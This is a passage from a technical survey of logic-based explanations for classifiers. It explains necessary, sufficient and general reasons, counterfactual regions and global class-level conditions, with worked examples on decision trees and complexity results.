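- X is x₂ or Y is not y₁;
- Y is not y₁ or Z is z₁.

Thirteen instances get this decision. The complete reason for one of them, (x₂, y₂, z₁), is "x₂, and either y₂ or z₁", which is true of only five of the thirteen. The other eight share no justification with that instance.

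The necessary reasons are {x₂} and {y₂, z₁}. Changing x₂ to x₁ flips the decision, but changing it to x₃ changes only the justification. Of the four ways to violate {y₂, z₁}, the two with y₁ flip the decision and the two with y₃ change only its justification.

Congruence explains why the word "necessary" fits. At least one of these literals must still hold for the decision to rest on the same grounds as before. This may be useful to somebody auditing a classifier, but it is little help to somebody who wants a different outcome.

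### Aiming at a chosen class

Darwiche and Ji can also produce the targeted explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues, which aim at a class the person has chosen. They merge all the other classes into one, compute the complete reason for membership in the merged class, and take the prime implicates of that reason.

Darwiche illustrates the method with a classifier that can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline. Changing the features in an ordinary necessary reason for a small loan may lead to either of the other outcomes. If we merge "small loan" with "decline", the only way to leave the merged class is to get the large loan.

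Darwiche and Ji give the example of a decision tree with two binary features and three classes, which puts the instance (x₂, y₁) in class c₂. The ordinary necessary reasons are {x₂} and {y₁}. Changing x₂ leads to c₁, and changing y₁ leads to c₃. If c₃ is the target, {y₁} is the only necessary reason, and violating it must lead to c₃ because the features are binary.

Merging also restores the hitting-set duality that targeted explanations otherwise lack. For a friend who wants the mountain on a "freezing, reading" day, the merged class is "beach or cinema". Reading alone guarantees that class, so {reading} is the only sufficient reason and the only necessary one, but it still doesn't include the new value, skiing.

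One common definition of a counterfactual explanation is an instance in another class that differs from the original in as few features as possible. The features that differ form a necessary reason of the smallest possible size. If all features are binary, each necessary reason of that size corresponds to exactly one such counterfactual.

### Computing reasons from trees, graphs and circuits

The complete reason is useful for computation because it can be small even when there are exponentially many sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth start from a classifier in the form of a particular kind of logical circuit, built from steps of the form "if Z then μ, otherwise ν". Their method has two stages:

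1. To each such step, add the alternative "μ and ν", which covers the case in which Z makes no difference.
2. Replace every literal that is false of the instance with "false".

For the classifier "if Z then X, otherwise Y" and an instance in which X, Y and Z are all true, the first stage adds the alternative "X and Y". The second stage leaves "X and Z, or X and Y", which contains both sufficient reasons. Without the first stage, "X and Y" would be lost. The whole procedure takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. Finding all the necessary characteristics afterwards takes time proportional to that size multiplied by the number of features.

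Darwiche and Ji found a formula that gives the complete reason directly for decision trees and, more generally, decision graphs, in which different branches may rejoin. It works for features with many values and for any number of classes. For a decision in class c, they build it from the bottom up:

- A leaf with class c becomes "true", and a leaf with any other class becomes "false".
- For a node that tests a feature X, take each outgoing branch in turn. If the instance's value of X leads down a different branch, write "the formula for this branch, or X keeps its current value". Otherwise write the formula for this branch alone.
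- Join the results with "and".

In a tree, each leaf of another class then gives one condition, consisting of the literals that would have to change for the instance to reach that leaf. The necessary reasons are the smallest of these conditions, so there are at most as many of them as leaves of other classes. Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that the number of necessary reasons grows at most linearly with the size of the tree.

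Suppose we draw the outings classifier as a tree that tests the temperature first and then, on mild and freezing days, the activity. For "freezing, reading" there are three leaves that are not cinema:

| Leaf | Condition it contributes |
|---|---|
| hot: beach | freezing |
| mild, climbing: mountain | freezing or reading |
| freezing, skiing: mountain | reading |

The middle condition is redundant because it contains the other two, so the necessary reasons are {freezing} and {reading}. In the table, the path to each leaf includes the new values ("hot", "skiing"), but the condition contains only the literals of the original instance.

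The polynomial method in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* uses the same idea for trees with binary features and two classes. For each path to a leaf of the opposite class, it collects the instance's literals that the path contradicts, then discards any set that contains a smaller one. The paper's example is a tree that recognises Cattleya orchids by four properties: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth. For an orchid with all four, seven paths lead to "not Cattleya", and they reduce to three contrastive explanations: sympodial growth alone, fragrance with leaf number, and fragrance with flower size.

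In that paper's experiments, inputs often had far more sufficient reasons than contrastive explanations. For trees that distinguished handwritten 4s from 9s, the median image had about 7.4 million sufficient reasons and 61 contrastive explanations. For spam detection the medians were 15,712 and 50. On Compas they were close, at 16 and 13. The median contrastive explanation had between two and four features on all twelve datasets in the table.

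Even a hundred necessary reasons are too many for most readers, so Darwiche and Ji also give an algorithm for finding only the shortest. It makes three passes over the complete reason:

1. Work out the length of the shortest implicate of each part. A literal has length 1. For parts joined by "or", add the lengths; for parts joined by "and", take the smallest.
2. Wherever parts are joined by "and", delete those whose length is above the minimum.
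3. Combine the literals that remain.

The complete reason for the rejected applicant is "failed interview, and either failed essay or both SAT below 1450 and medium GPA". The part after the first "and" has length 2, while "failed interview" has length 1. The algorithm deletes the longer part, leaving {failed interview} as the only shortest necessary reason.

Adding the lengths is correct only if parts joined by "or" share no features, and Darwiche and Ji prove that their formula for graphs always meets this condition. The running time is then at most proportional to the size of the formula times the number of shortest reasons. Finding the shortest sufficient reasons remains NP-hard, even for decision trees.

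They tested their algorithms on ten decision trees learned from public datasets and five decision graphs compiled from Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic models. There were 13,963 instances in all, with a limit of 60 seconds for each. A selection of the averages per instance:

| Classifier | Nodes | Necessary reasons | Seconds to find all | Shortest necessary reasons | Seconds to find the shortest |
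|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (tree) | 726 | 5.6 | 0.0004 | 2.9 | 0.0003 |
| spambase (tree) | 189 | 16.9 | 0.0007 | 4.1 | 0.0003 |
| mnist-784 (tree) | 4,365 | 103.9 | 0.0099 | 11.5 | 0.0008 |
| mooring (graph) | 14,468 | 216.3 | 0.7678 | 16.2 | 0.0189 |
| math-skills (graph) | 3,693,629 | 9.9 | 0.4271 | 3.4 | 0.0290 |

The algorithm for the shortest necessary reasons never timed out. A standard method for finding all of them timed out on 19 instances, all from the graphs. For sufficient reasons, the standard method timed out on 2,222 instances, and Darwiche and Ji's algorithm for the shortest ones timed out on 37.

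These experiments measured speed, but whether the features are binary matters more to the person receiving the explanation. All the features in the five graphs are binary, so every violation of a necessary reason flips the decision. Each of the ten trees has at least one feature with three or more values, and one feature in the tree for images of clothing has 29. Some of the extra values come from numerical features that a tree compares with several thresholds. Darwiche and Ji did not count how many violations of the trees' necessary reasons leave the decision unchanged.

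## Reasons that list sets of values so that every violation flips the decision, 2023

An ordinary necessary reason, such as "medium GPA, failed essay", gives only the applicant's current value for each feature. In 2023 Ji and Darwiche proposed general necessary reasons, which give a list of values instead. The list always includes the applicant's current value and may include others. Violating the reason means moving to values that are not listed, and every violation flips the decision. For this applicant, the general necessary reason is "low or medium GPA, or failed essay". The only way to violate it is to get a high GPA and pass the essay, which leads to admission.

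### Six ways to change Susan's weight and blood type

The main example is a patient called Susan, who is at least 55, is overweight and has blood type A. A classifier flags her as susceptible to a disease. Her age is one ordinary necessary reason, since the classifier would not flag her if she were under 55. The other is her weight and blood type together. Weight has two other values (under and normal) and blood type has three (B, AB and O), so there are six ways to change both.

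Two general necessary reasons cover these two features:

- overweight, or blood type A, B or AB;
- overweight or underweight, or blood type A or B.

To violate the first reason, Susan would need to have blood type O and be normal weight or underweight. To violate the second, she would need to be normal weight and have blood type AB or O. Being normal weight with type O violates both, so the two reasons together cover three changes. The other three possible changes leave her flagged.

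Ji and Darwiche also give a variant of the classifier. It flags Susan too, and her ordinary necessary reasons are the same. But there is only one general necessary reason for weight and blood type, "overweight or normal weight, or blood type A or O". The general reasons settle all six changes for both classifiers:

| New weight | New blood type | Original classifier | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| under | B | flagged | not flagged |
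| under | AB | flagged | not flagged |
| under | O | not flagged | flagged |
| normal | B | flagged | flagged |
| normal | AB | not flagged | flagged |
| normal | O | not flagged | flagged |

A person who had only the ordinary reasons could not tell the two classifiers apart, and no change works for both, so the person would not know which change to make.

The ordinary sufficient reasons are also the same for both classifiers: Susan's age with her blood type, and her age with her weight. The reasons that list sets of values differ here too. In the original, anyone 55 or over with blood type A or B is always flagged, and so is anyone 55 or over who is overweight. In the variant, anyone 55 or over with type A or O is always flagged, and so is anyone 55 or over who is not underweight.

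### The condition that changes "some" to "every"

Ji and Darwiche define both kinds of necessary reason as a clause σ, a statement whose parts are joined by "or". Let I be the instance and Δ the formula that describes its class. They write I∖∖σ for the part of the instance that concerns features not mentioned in σ. The formula (I∖∖σ) ∧ ¬σ then describes every instance that someone could reach by violating σ and leaving all other features alone. Their Definitions 7 and 8 compare as follows:

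| | Ordinary necessary reason | General necessary reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of σ | single values from the instance | lists of values, each including the instance's own |
| Effect of a violation | (I∖∖σ) ∧ ¬σ ⊭ Δ | (I∖∖σ) ∧ ¬σ ⊨ ¬Δ |
| Which clauses qualify | the strongest ones | the strongest ones, unless another qualifying clause uses only some of the same features |

The middle row shows the difference between "some" and "every", where ⊨ means "guarantees" and ⊭ means "does not guarantee". Violating an ordinary reason does not guarantee that the instance stays in its class, so at least one violation must take it out. Violating a general reason guarantees that the instance leaves the class.

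Requiring every violation to flip the decision would not have been enough on its own, because with single values often no reason meets that requirement. For the outing on a "freezing, reading" day, for example, there is no part of the instance for which every change flips the decision. Lists of values solve this by narrowing what counts as a violation. Given any change that flips the decision, one can build a clause by listing, for each feature the change alters, every value except the new one. This clause has exactly one violation, which flips the decision.

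"Strongest" means that the lists should be as short as possible, so that each reason covers as many successful changes as it can. The general necessary reasons for "freezing, reading" are "freezing or mild" and "reading or climbing". The first is violated only by a change to hot weather, and the second only by a change to skiing. The reader can work out the new value from what the list leaves out, so these reasons contain the same information as a counterfactual explanation.

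By Proposition 11 in the paper, if we cut every list in a general necessary reason down to the instance's own value, we get an ordinary necessary reason, and we can get every ordinary one this way. So the general reasons involve the same sets of features as the ordinary ones, and add lists of values. One ordinary reason may correspond to several general ones, as with Susan's weight and blood type in the original classifier. If all features are binary, the two kinds of reason are the same.

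A general reason is no longer part of the instance, though, and Ji and Darwiche note that an earlier axiom by Amgoud and Ben-Naim rules out such explanations.

### Thresholds for numerical features

Lists are especially useful for numbers, because neighbouring ranges in a list combine into one longer range. Ji and Darwiche use a decision tree that compares age with 18 and 40, and body mass index (BMI) with 25, 27 and 30. The tree returns "yes" for a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28.

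The ordinary necessary reasons are "age 40 or over" and "BMI from 27 up to 30". Leaving the BMI range in either direction may not change the decision, because a BMI of 26 or 32 still gives "yes". The general necessary reasons are "age 18 or over" and "BMI 25 or over". They give both the direction and size of the change needed: the decision flips if the BMI falls below 25 while the age stays the same.

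The sufficient reasons improve too. The only ordinary sufficient reason is the whole instance, "age 40 or over and BMI from 27 up to 30", so it doesn't show what is irrelevant to the decision. The general sufficient reasons are "age 18 or over and BMI 27 or over" and "age 40 or over and BMI 25 or over".

### The general reason and the selection operator

Ordinary necessary reasons are prime implicates of the complete reason, which uses only literals of the instance. Ji and Darwiche replace the complete reason with a weaker formula, the general reason, which may use any list of values that the instance implies, such as "freezing or mild" on a freezing day.

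In Darwiche's example, a classifier flags Rob, who has diabetes, is underweight and has blood type A. The complete reason is that he has diabetes and blood type A. The general reason also contains weaker justifications. One is that he has diabetes and his blood type is neither AB nor O. Another is that he has diabetes, his weight is not normal and his blood type is not O.

To compute the general reason, Ji and Darwiche define a selection operator. As before, Δ|xᵢ is the formula Δ with feature X fixed at the value xᵢ:

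∀̄xᵢ·Δ = Δ ∧ (Δ|xᵢ)

This operator keeps a member of the class only if it would still be a member after X took the value xᵢ. Applying the operator to every value in the instance, in any order, gives the general reason. An instance satisfies the general reason if it belongs to the class and stays in it when we change any of its features to their values in the instance we are explaining.

The complete reason for the cinema on a "freezing, reading" day is true of that day alone. The general reason keeps more of the four cinema days:

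- "Mild, reading" stays, because resetting the weather to freezing gives the original instance.
- "Freezing, climbing" stays, because resetting the activity to reading does the same.
- "Mild, skiing" goes, because resetting only the weather gives "freezing, skiing", a mountain day.

By Proposition 12, the general necessary reasons are the variable-minimal prime implicates of the general reason. A prime implicate is variable-minimal if no other prime implicate uses a proper subset of its features.

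### Why the set of features must be minimal

In the Boolean case, a prime implicate is automatically minimal, because the only way to strengthen an "or" statement is to drop a feature. When the statement lists sets of values for its features, removing a value also strengthens it. A statement may therefore be as strong as possible in its values and still involve more features than it needs.

The outings example contains such a clause: "freezing, or reading or skiing". Violating it means going climbing in hot or mild weather, either of which flips the decision. The clause meets every condition in the definition except the last one. Violating it takes two changes, but changing the weather to hot would have been enough. Ji and Darwiche prove that whenever a clause is not variable-minimal, another clause can be violated by changing only some of the same features.

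The requirement is also needed for the guarantee to hold when we work from prime implicates. "Freezing or reading" is a prime implicate of the general reason for the cinema, since all three remaining days satisfy it, but "mild, skiing" violates it and is still a cinema day. A more extreme example in the paper has three features with three values each. One prime implicate mentions all three features, and none of its eight violations flips the decision. Variable-minimality excludes it because another prime implicate mentions only two of the features.

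Because every violation of a general necessary reason must flip the decision, these reasons miss some changes that would also flip it. For example, going climbing in mild weather would get our friend to the mountain, though neither change would do so alone. No general necessary reason includes this option, because some other change to each feature would flip the decision by itself. Liu and Lorini's method did find the option when we described the weather and activities with yes-or-no features.

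Sufficient reasons can also leave out information. Susan's original classifier flags underweight people of 55 or over with type AB, but neither of her general sufficient reasons covers them. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that the general reason can contain information missing from both lists of reasons.

### Computing the reasons, and what it costs

For decision trees and graphs, Ji and Darwiche give a formula for the general reason that closely resembles the earlier one for the complete reason. The earlier formula added "or X keeps its current value" to each branch that the instance does not follow. The new one adds "or X has any value that does not lead down this branch". In the outings tree, the three leaves that are not cinema now give these conditions:

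| Leaf | Condition it contributes |
|---|---|
| hot: beach | freezing or mild |
| mild, climbing: mountain | hot or freezing, or reading or skiing |
| freezing, skiing: mountain | reading or climbing |

We can delete the middle condition because it uses both features, while each of the others uses only one. The remaining two are the general necessary reasons.

Usually the conditions also need to be combined through resolution. If two clauses both restrict feature X, and neither list of values for X contains the other, resolution produces a new clause. The new clause limits X to the values common to both lists and joins this condition by "or" to everything else in the two clauses.

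Susan's original classifier shows how this works. Suppose we start with one clause for each of the three successful changes, listing every value except the new ones:

1. Underweight with type O: "normal or over, or A, B or AB".
2. Normal weight with type O: "under or over, or A, B or AB".
3. Normal weight with type AB: "under or over, or A, B or O".

Resolving clauses 1 and 2 on weight leaves only "over" in the weight list, so the result is "over, or A, B or AB". Resolving clauses 2 and 3 on blood type gives "under or over, or A or B". These are Susan's two general necessary reasons, and they make the three starting clauses redundant.

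Ji and Darwiche prove that repeating this step until nothing new appears, and removing every clause that a stronger one implies, yields all the prime implicates. They also prove that clauses with unnecessary features can be deleted after each step. Deleting them early is safe because every list contains the instance's own value. Two lists for the same feature therefore always overlap, and a new clause keeps every feature of its parents.

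For a decision tree, the number of clauses before resolution is at most the number of nodes in the formula. The paper gives no comparable limit for resolution and reports no experiments or running times.

The list of general necessary reasons can be very long even for a small decision tree. Let X and Y each have an original value and ten new ones, numbered 1 to 10, and suppose the decision flips exactly when both features change and their new numbers differ. A tree with 21 leaves can represent this classifier, and its only ordinary necessary reason is X and Y together. Each general necessary reason splits the ten numbers into two nonempty groups, one for X's new value and one for Y's, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> − 2 = 1,022 of them. Far fewer would cover all 90 changes that flip the decision, but all 1,022 meet the definition. By contrast, a tree never has more ordinary necessary reasons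 than it has leaves of other classes.

### Inflated explanations

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, also replace single values with lists, but concentrate on sufficient reasons. In one example, a classifier predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and car colour. Adults are not a risk. Young adults and seniors are a risk if their car is red, blue, green or black, but not if it is silver or white. For a young adult with a red car, the ordinary sufficient reason is "young adult, red". The inflated version is "young adult or senior, and red, blue, green or black".

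Izza and colleagues propose two ways to inflate a contrastive explanation, and neither requires every change to flip the decision. The simpler one allows more values for the features that stay fixed. If the explanation is the car's colour, inflation turns the fixed age group into a list of age groups, but it doesn't add any information about which colour to choose. It also weakens the claim, as they acknowledge. The definition requires only one instance with a different class, and allowing more values for the fixed features can only make such an instance easier to find.

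Their stronger version keeps the other features fixed and lists new values for the features that change. This is closer to what a person needs, but it requires only that some choice from the lists flip the decision. For the young driver, "silver or white" qualifies, and both colours flip the decision, but "silver, white or blue" also qualifies even though blue does not flip it. They suggest finding a tighter explanation by starting with all values and shrinking the lists. If we continue until we can remove nothing more, one new value remains for each feature, which gives an ordinary counterfactual explanation.

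The experiments cover only sufficient reasons. Izza and colleagues trained random forests of 100 trees on 38 public datasets, found one sufficient reason for each sampled instance and inflated it. They added values on all but three datasets, which have only binary features and so leave nothing to add. Finding and inflating a reason took about 7 seconds on average. It took much less on most datasets, but on wpbc, a breast-cancer dataset, inflation raised the average from 0.8 to 144 seconds. Features with many thresholds cause such delays because the program has to check each added range with a solver.

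### Returning a whole region of successful changes

A more direct way to give the new values is to describe the region in which the decision is different. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) does this for decision trees. Each path from root to leaf is a set of linear inequalities, such as "age is over 30.5". The user describes the original instance, chooses a target class and adds any restrictions, for example that age may not decrease. The program combines these with each path that leads to the target class, discards impossible combinations and returns the rest as "contrastive constraints" on the new instance.

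In the simplest example, a tree assigns class 0 if x₁ + x₂ is less than 5 and class 1 otherwise. The instance has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2, and the user requires x₁ to stay the same. The answer is "x₁ = 2 and x₂ ≥ 3". Every point that satisfies it is in class 1, because the answer includes all the conditions on the path to a class 1 leaf. The program can also minimise the distance from the original instance, which gives x₂ = 3.

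An example with census data shows why a range of values is more useful than the name of a feature. A decision tree predicts that a 61-year-old man earns at most $50,000 a year. A user asks what would change the prediction if the man's race, sex and type of employer stayed the same and his age and education did not decrease. ReasonX returns two ranges for his capital gain: above 5,095.5 and up to 5,316.5, or above 7,055.5. Neither range includes a gain of 6,000. An ordinary necessary reason could only identify capital gain as the feature to change, so a reader would probably infer that any large enough increase would do.

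State and colleagues also trained a tree on each half of the dataset, to imitate a model that changes after retraining. The ranges above come from one tree. The other tree's ranges begin at 5,119 and 7,073.5, so a gain of 5,100 would flip the decision of the first tree but not the second. If the user supplies both trees, the program can find the changes that work for both, but it cannot guarantee anything about a future model.

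The "every change" guarantee also requires that the tree itself makes the decision. ReasonX can explain other models through a surrogate, a tree trained to imitate them, but then some points in the region may not flip the original model's decision. To estimate the share that do flip it, ReasonX samples 10,000 points from the region by default and runs the original model on them. In one example, an XGBoost model assigned 99.8% of the sampled points to the target class. ReasonX can make this estimate only if the numerical features have limits and the other features are fixed.

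State and colleagues tested ReasonX on 100 instances from each of five datasets, four of them about credit, using trees of depth 3. When the tree was the model itself, ReasonX found an answer for between 74% and 95% of the instances. Most failures occurred because the query used the instance's true class, but the tree had predicted a different one.

State and colleagues also compared ReasonX with DiCE, a widely used program for generating counterfactual examples, on the census data. Using a surrogate of depth 3, ReasonX found an answer for 96% of the instances, while DiCE always found one. ReasonX's closest examples were on average 0.065 from the original instance, compared with 0.82 for DiCE when it generated five examples per instance. This distance is the sum of the changes in all features, each scaled so that its largest possible change is 1. But ReasonX measures the distance to the surrogate's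 boundary, and this surrogate agreed with the original model on only 92% of held-out cases, so some of those close examples may not flip the original decision. State and colleagues did not test whether people find regions easier to use than single examples, and they leave that question to future user studies.

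## Necessary reasons for a whole class, 2022 to 2026

Susan's general necessary reasons apply only to Susan. Another patient the same classifier flags would need a new explanation, and neither explanation would show what all flagged patients have in common. A global necessary reason is a condition that every instance of a class meets, so it does show this. We find one by looking at all members of the class together instead of changing one member's features.

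### Core literals

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022) distinguish literals that are relevant to a class from literals that are core to it. A literal is relevant if some member of the class has it and could leave the class if that feature alone changed. A literal is core if every member has it. Every core literal is also relevant, but many relevant literals are not core.

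Their example is a smaller version of the college admissions classifier, with four yes-or-no features: exam passed, first application, work experience and good grades. It admits everyone who passed the exam except first-time applicants with neither work experience nor good grades. All seven of the sixteen possible applicants it admits passed the exam, so "passed the exam" is core to admission. Good grades are only relevant, because they decide the outcome for a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has no work experience, but other applicants get in without them.

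The core literals of a class are the literals that all its members share. In the outings example, the beach has one core literal, "hot", and the mountain and the cinema have none. A class has no core literals if two of its members have no value in common, as with "mild, skiing" and "freezing, reading" for the cinema.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim define a class explainer as a function that takes a classifier and a class and returns a set of reasons, each of which is a set of literals. They propose ten axioms for such explainers. Six of them bear on necessary reasons:

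- Coreness: every literal in every reason is core to the class.
- Completeness: every core literal appears in some reason.
- Exhaustivity: every relevant literal appears in some reason.
- Success: there is always at least one reason.
- Explainability: no reason is empty.
- Coherence: reasons for two different classes always contradict each other.

An explainer satisfies Coreness and Completeness exactly when the literals in its reasons, taken together, are the core literals of the class. No explainer can satisfy both Coreness and Exhaustivity, because a literal such as "good grades" can be relevant without being core. The minimal sufficient reasons for a class satisfy all ten axioms except Coreness.

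Coreness alone still leaves a choice of which core literals to put together. Amgoud and Ben-Naim describe three explainers. Suppose the core literals of a class are "employed" and "no debt":

| Explainer | Reasons it returns | If the class has no core literals |
|---|---|---|
| all sets of core literals | the empty set; employed; no debt; employed and no debt | the empty set |
| smallest non-empty sets | employed; no debt | nothing |
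| largest set | employed and no debt | the empty set |

For a class without core literals, an explainer that satisfies Coreness must therefore violate Success or Explainability. Amgoud and Cooper give up Success. They define a global necessary reason as a non-empty set of core literals. They prove that an explainer returns only such reasons exactly when it satisfies Coreness and Non-Triviality, their name for Explainability.

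### What a core literal guarantees

An instance that lacks a core literal is never in the class, whatever its other features are. No reason for a single instance can give such a strong guarantee. On a "mild, climbing" day, for example, changing the temperature is certain to rule out the mountain only if the friend still wants to climb.

A global necessary reason is also easier to violate. If it contains several core literals, changing any one of them is enough, whereas violating a necessary reason for a single instance requires changing all its features.

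An instance can have all the core literals of a class without belonging to it. Eight of the sixteen possible applicants passed the exam, and the classifier rejects one of them. The beach example does not show this because every hot day in it is a beach day. These reasons violate Coherence because core literals do not guarantee membership. If a bank gives both small and large loans only to people with jobs, "employed" is a core literal of both classes, so the two reasons do not contradict each other.

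A core literal also does not determine which class an instance moves to. The outing for a "hot, climbing" day changes to the mountain if the weather turns mild and to the cinema if it turns freezing.

### Why many classes have no core literals

One reason a class may have no core literals is its size. If a feature has three values, each value occurs in a third of all possible instances, so a class that contains more than a third of them cannot have a core literal for that feature. The cinema class contains four of the nine days, which is too many. With yes-or-no features the limit is a half, and the small admissions classifier rejects nine of its sixteen possible applicants, so rejection has no core literals.

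With only two classes, therefore, at most one can have core literals, unless the decision depends on a single yes-or-no feature. The two classes together contain every instance, so both can stay within the limit of half only if each contains exactly half. If an admitted applicant has a global necessary reason of this kind, a rejected applicant almost never does.

Small classes can also lack core literals, because a single exception stops a literal from being core. The full admissions classifier, which has a fifth feature for a rich hometown, admits 12 of 32 possible applicants, ten of whom passed the exam. The other two get in with good grades, work experience and a rich hometown, so "passed the exam" is not core. That holds even if nobody like those two ever applies, because Amgoud and Ben-Naim treat every possible instance as a reasonable case.

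Amgoud and Cooper call the global approach "overly rigid" for explaining a single decision. (They attribute the missing reasons for the mountain and the cinema to the fact that every literal involved also occurs in other classes. That is not what their definition tests. Some rejected applicants passed the exam, but it is still core to admission in the small classifier. A literal fails to be core only if some member of the class lacks it.)

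### Necessary conditions with "or"

A class without core literals can still have a necessary condition. For example, every cinema day is mild or freezing. That condition is not a literal, but breaking it guarantees a different outing.

We can find such conditions by looking for values that rule out the class. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva did this in 2019, when they defined a counterexample to a class as a minimal set of feature values that no member has in full. Calautti and colleagues point out that the negation of a counterexample is a global necessary reason in the form of an "or" statement. The cinema and the mountain have seven between them:

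| Class | Values that rule it out | Necessary condition |
|---|---|---|
| cinema | hot | mild or freezing |
| cinema | mild, climbing | not mild, or not climbing |
| cinema | freezing, skiing | not freezing, or not skiing |
| mountain | hot | mild or freezing |
| mountain | reading | climbing or skiing |
| mountain | mild, skiing | not mild, or not skiing |
| mountain | freezing, climbing | not freezing, or not climbing |

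Together, the conditions for a class describe it exactly, because every instance outside the class contains at least one counterexample. Darwiche and Ji's five conditions for admission, such as "passed the exam or has good grades", are of this kind. So the full admissions classifier has five global necessary reasons, although none is a core literal.

Counterexamples also have a hitting-set relationship with the minimal sets of values that guarantee the class. As *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* explains, every counterexample contradicts every such set on at least one feature. Otherwise some instance would match both and have to be in the class and outside it at once. For example, "mild, reading" guarantees the cinema, and the counterexample "mild, climbing" contradicts it on the activity.

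### The tightest condition

Calautti and colleagues define a global necessary reason for a class c of a classifier M as a condition φ such that, for every instance x, if M(x) = c, then x satisfies φ. In principle φ could be any logical condition. But if "or" were unrestricted, one could simply list all the members of the class, which would be accurate but might be exponentially long. They therefore allow only conditions made by joining three kinds of statement with "and":

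- a feature has a given value;
- two features have the same value;
- two features have different values.

All features are binary, and there are two classes. Saying that two features have the same value is a limited form of "or", because it means both are 0 or both are 1.

The empty condition, which every instance satisfies, is a global necessary reason, but it is uninformative because it excludes nobody. A necessary condition is true of the whole class and may also be true of some outsiders. The fewer outsiders satisfy it, the more informative it is about the class. For the small admissions classifier, all sixteen possible applicants satisfy the empty condition, while only eight satisfy "passed the exam", namely the seven who get in and one who does not.

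A necessary condition is tightest by cardinality if no other necessary condition is true of fewer instances. It is tightest by inclusion if no other necessary condition is true of only a proper subset of the same instances. Calautti and colleagues prove that the two criteria always select the same conditions. Suppose φ is tightest by inclusion, but another necessary condition ψ is true of fewer instances. Then "φ and ψ" is also necessary and is true of only some of the instances that satisfy φ, which contradicts the assumption about φ.

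The tightest condition is unique in meaning, though it can be written in several ways. For example, "X is 1 and Y is 1" means the same as "X is 1, and X and Y are equal". One finds the condition by testing each individual statement in the language and joining those that are true of the whole class. With n features there are n² + n statements to test, excluding duplicates and trivial ones. The small admissions classifier therefore needs 20 tests, and only "passed the exam" is true of the whole class.

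This language can describe some classes that have no core literals. If a classifier outputs "yes" exactly when X and Y agree, neither feature has a fixed value in the "yes" class, but "X and Y are equal" describes the class exactly. If the classifier outputs "yes" when at least one of X and Y is 1, the only necessary condition it can express is the empty one. The full admissions classifier has the same problem, because none of its five "or" conditions can be expressed in the language.

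The restriction to binary features is less severe than it looks. We can again describe the outings with six yes-or-no features and ask whether the outing is the mountain. Impossible days, such as one that is both hot and mild, count as "not the mountain". The tightest condition is then that the weather is mild or freezing but not both, it is not hot, the friend does not prefer reading, it is mild exactly when the friend prefers climbing, and it is freezing exactly when the friend prefers skiing. Only the two mountain days satisfy it. For the cinema, the same method adds only "not hot" to the rules about which days are possible. Six days satisfy the resulting condition, and four of them are cinema days.

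### The cost of checking a necessary condition

Calautti and colleagues measure how hard it is to check a proposed condition for four families of classifier: perceptrons, multilayer perceptrons, decision trees and binary decision diagrams. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network, and a binary decision diagram is a decision graph with yes-or-no features.

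| Classifier | Is this condition necessary? | Is it the tightest necessary condition? |
|---|---|---|
| perceptron | in L | in L |
| decision tree | in L | in L |
| binary decision diagram | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| multilayer perceptron | co-NP-complete | DP-complete |

The entries are complexity classes:

- L contains problems that a program can solve with very little working memory, an amount that grows with the logarithm of the input size.
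- NL has the same memory limit but allows the program to guess. Problems in L and NL can all be solved in polynomial time.
- co-NP contains problems for which a "no" has a short proof that is quick to check. Here the proof is a member of the class that breaks the condition.
- DP contains problems that combine a co-NP question with an NP question, for which a "yes" has a short proof.

"Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. "In L" gives only an upper limit.

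For a decision tree, one can check each statement in the condition against each path that leads to the class. If a path doesn't test a feature, its instances include both values of that feature, so a statement that fixes the value doesn't hold for the whole class. For a perceptron, one can make a statement false and set all the other features to favour the class. If the resulting instance is still outside the class, every member of the class satisfies the statement.

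A neural network has no such shortcut, because its features can interact in arbitrary ways. Checking that a condition is necessary requires ruling out every possible exception. Checking that it is also the tightest necessary condition requires finding an exception to every statement it does not already imply, and this second check is the NP part of the DP problem.

These results also determine how long it takes to find the tightest condition. The first three families need polynomial time, while neural networks need a polynomial number of solver queries, each of which may be slow. Amgoud and Cooper reach a similar result for core literals when the classifier is an arbitrary logical formula with binary features. Checking a global necessary reason is then co-NP-complete and finding one is NP-hard, but n queries are enough. Amgoud and Cooper start from a member of the class, so each feature has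 only one candidate value. Neither paper reports experiments, and Calautti and colleagues leave specialised algorithms to future work.

### Why sufficient conditions cost more

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026), in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, reverse the implication. A global sufficient reason is a condition that guarantees that every instance satisfying it is in the class. In their example, a bank approves anyone who has stable employment and gives the same answer to "existing debt?" and "good credit history?". An employed applicant can therefore get a loan with no debt and a poor history, or with debt and a good history. Core literals do not provide this guarantee, which is useful to somebody who wants to enter a class.

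A sufficient condition may leave out some members of the class, so the most informative ones cover the most instances. For these conditions, the two criteria, inclusion and cardinality, no longer agree. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a job, as well as unemployed people who have neither debts nor dependants. "Employed" covers four of the eight possible applicants, and "no debts and no dependants" covers two. Neither condition can be extended without including someone the bank rejects, so both are largest by inclusion, but only "employed" is largest by cardinality. Joining them with "or" would cover the whole class, but the language used for conditions does not allow it.

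| Classifier | Is this condition sufficient? | Is it largest by cardinality? | Is it largest by inclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| perceptron | in L | in L | in co-NP |
| binary decision diagram | co-NP-complete | in Π₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| multilayer perceptron | co-NP-complete | in Π₂ᵖ; NP-hard and co-NP-hard | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem in Π₂ᵖ is to decide whether, for every choice of one kind, some choice of another kind exists. Here, for every larger condition, there must be an instance that satisfies it but gets the wrong class. It is not yet known exactly how hard the cardinality question is for decision diagrams and neural networks, or how hard the inclusion question is for perceptrons. The 2026 paper does not treat decision trees separately.

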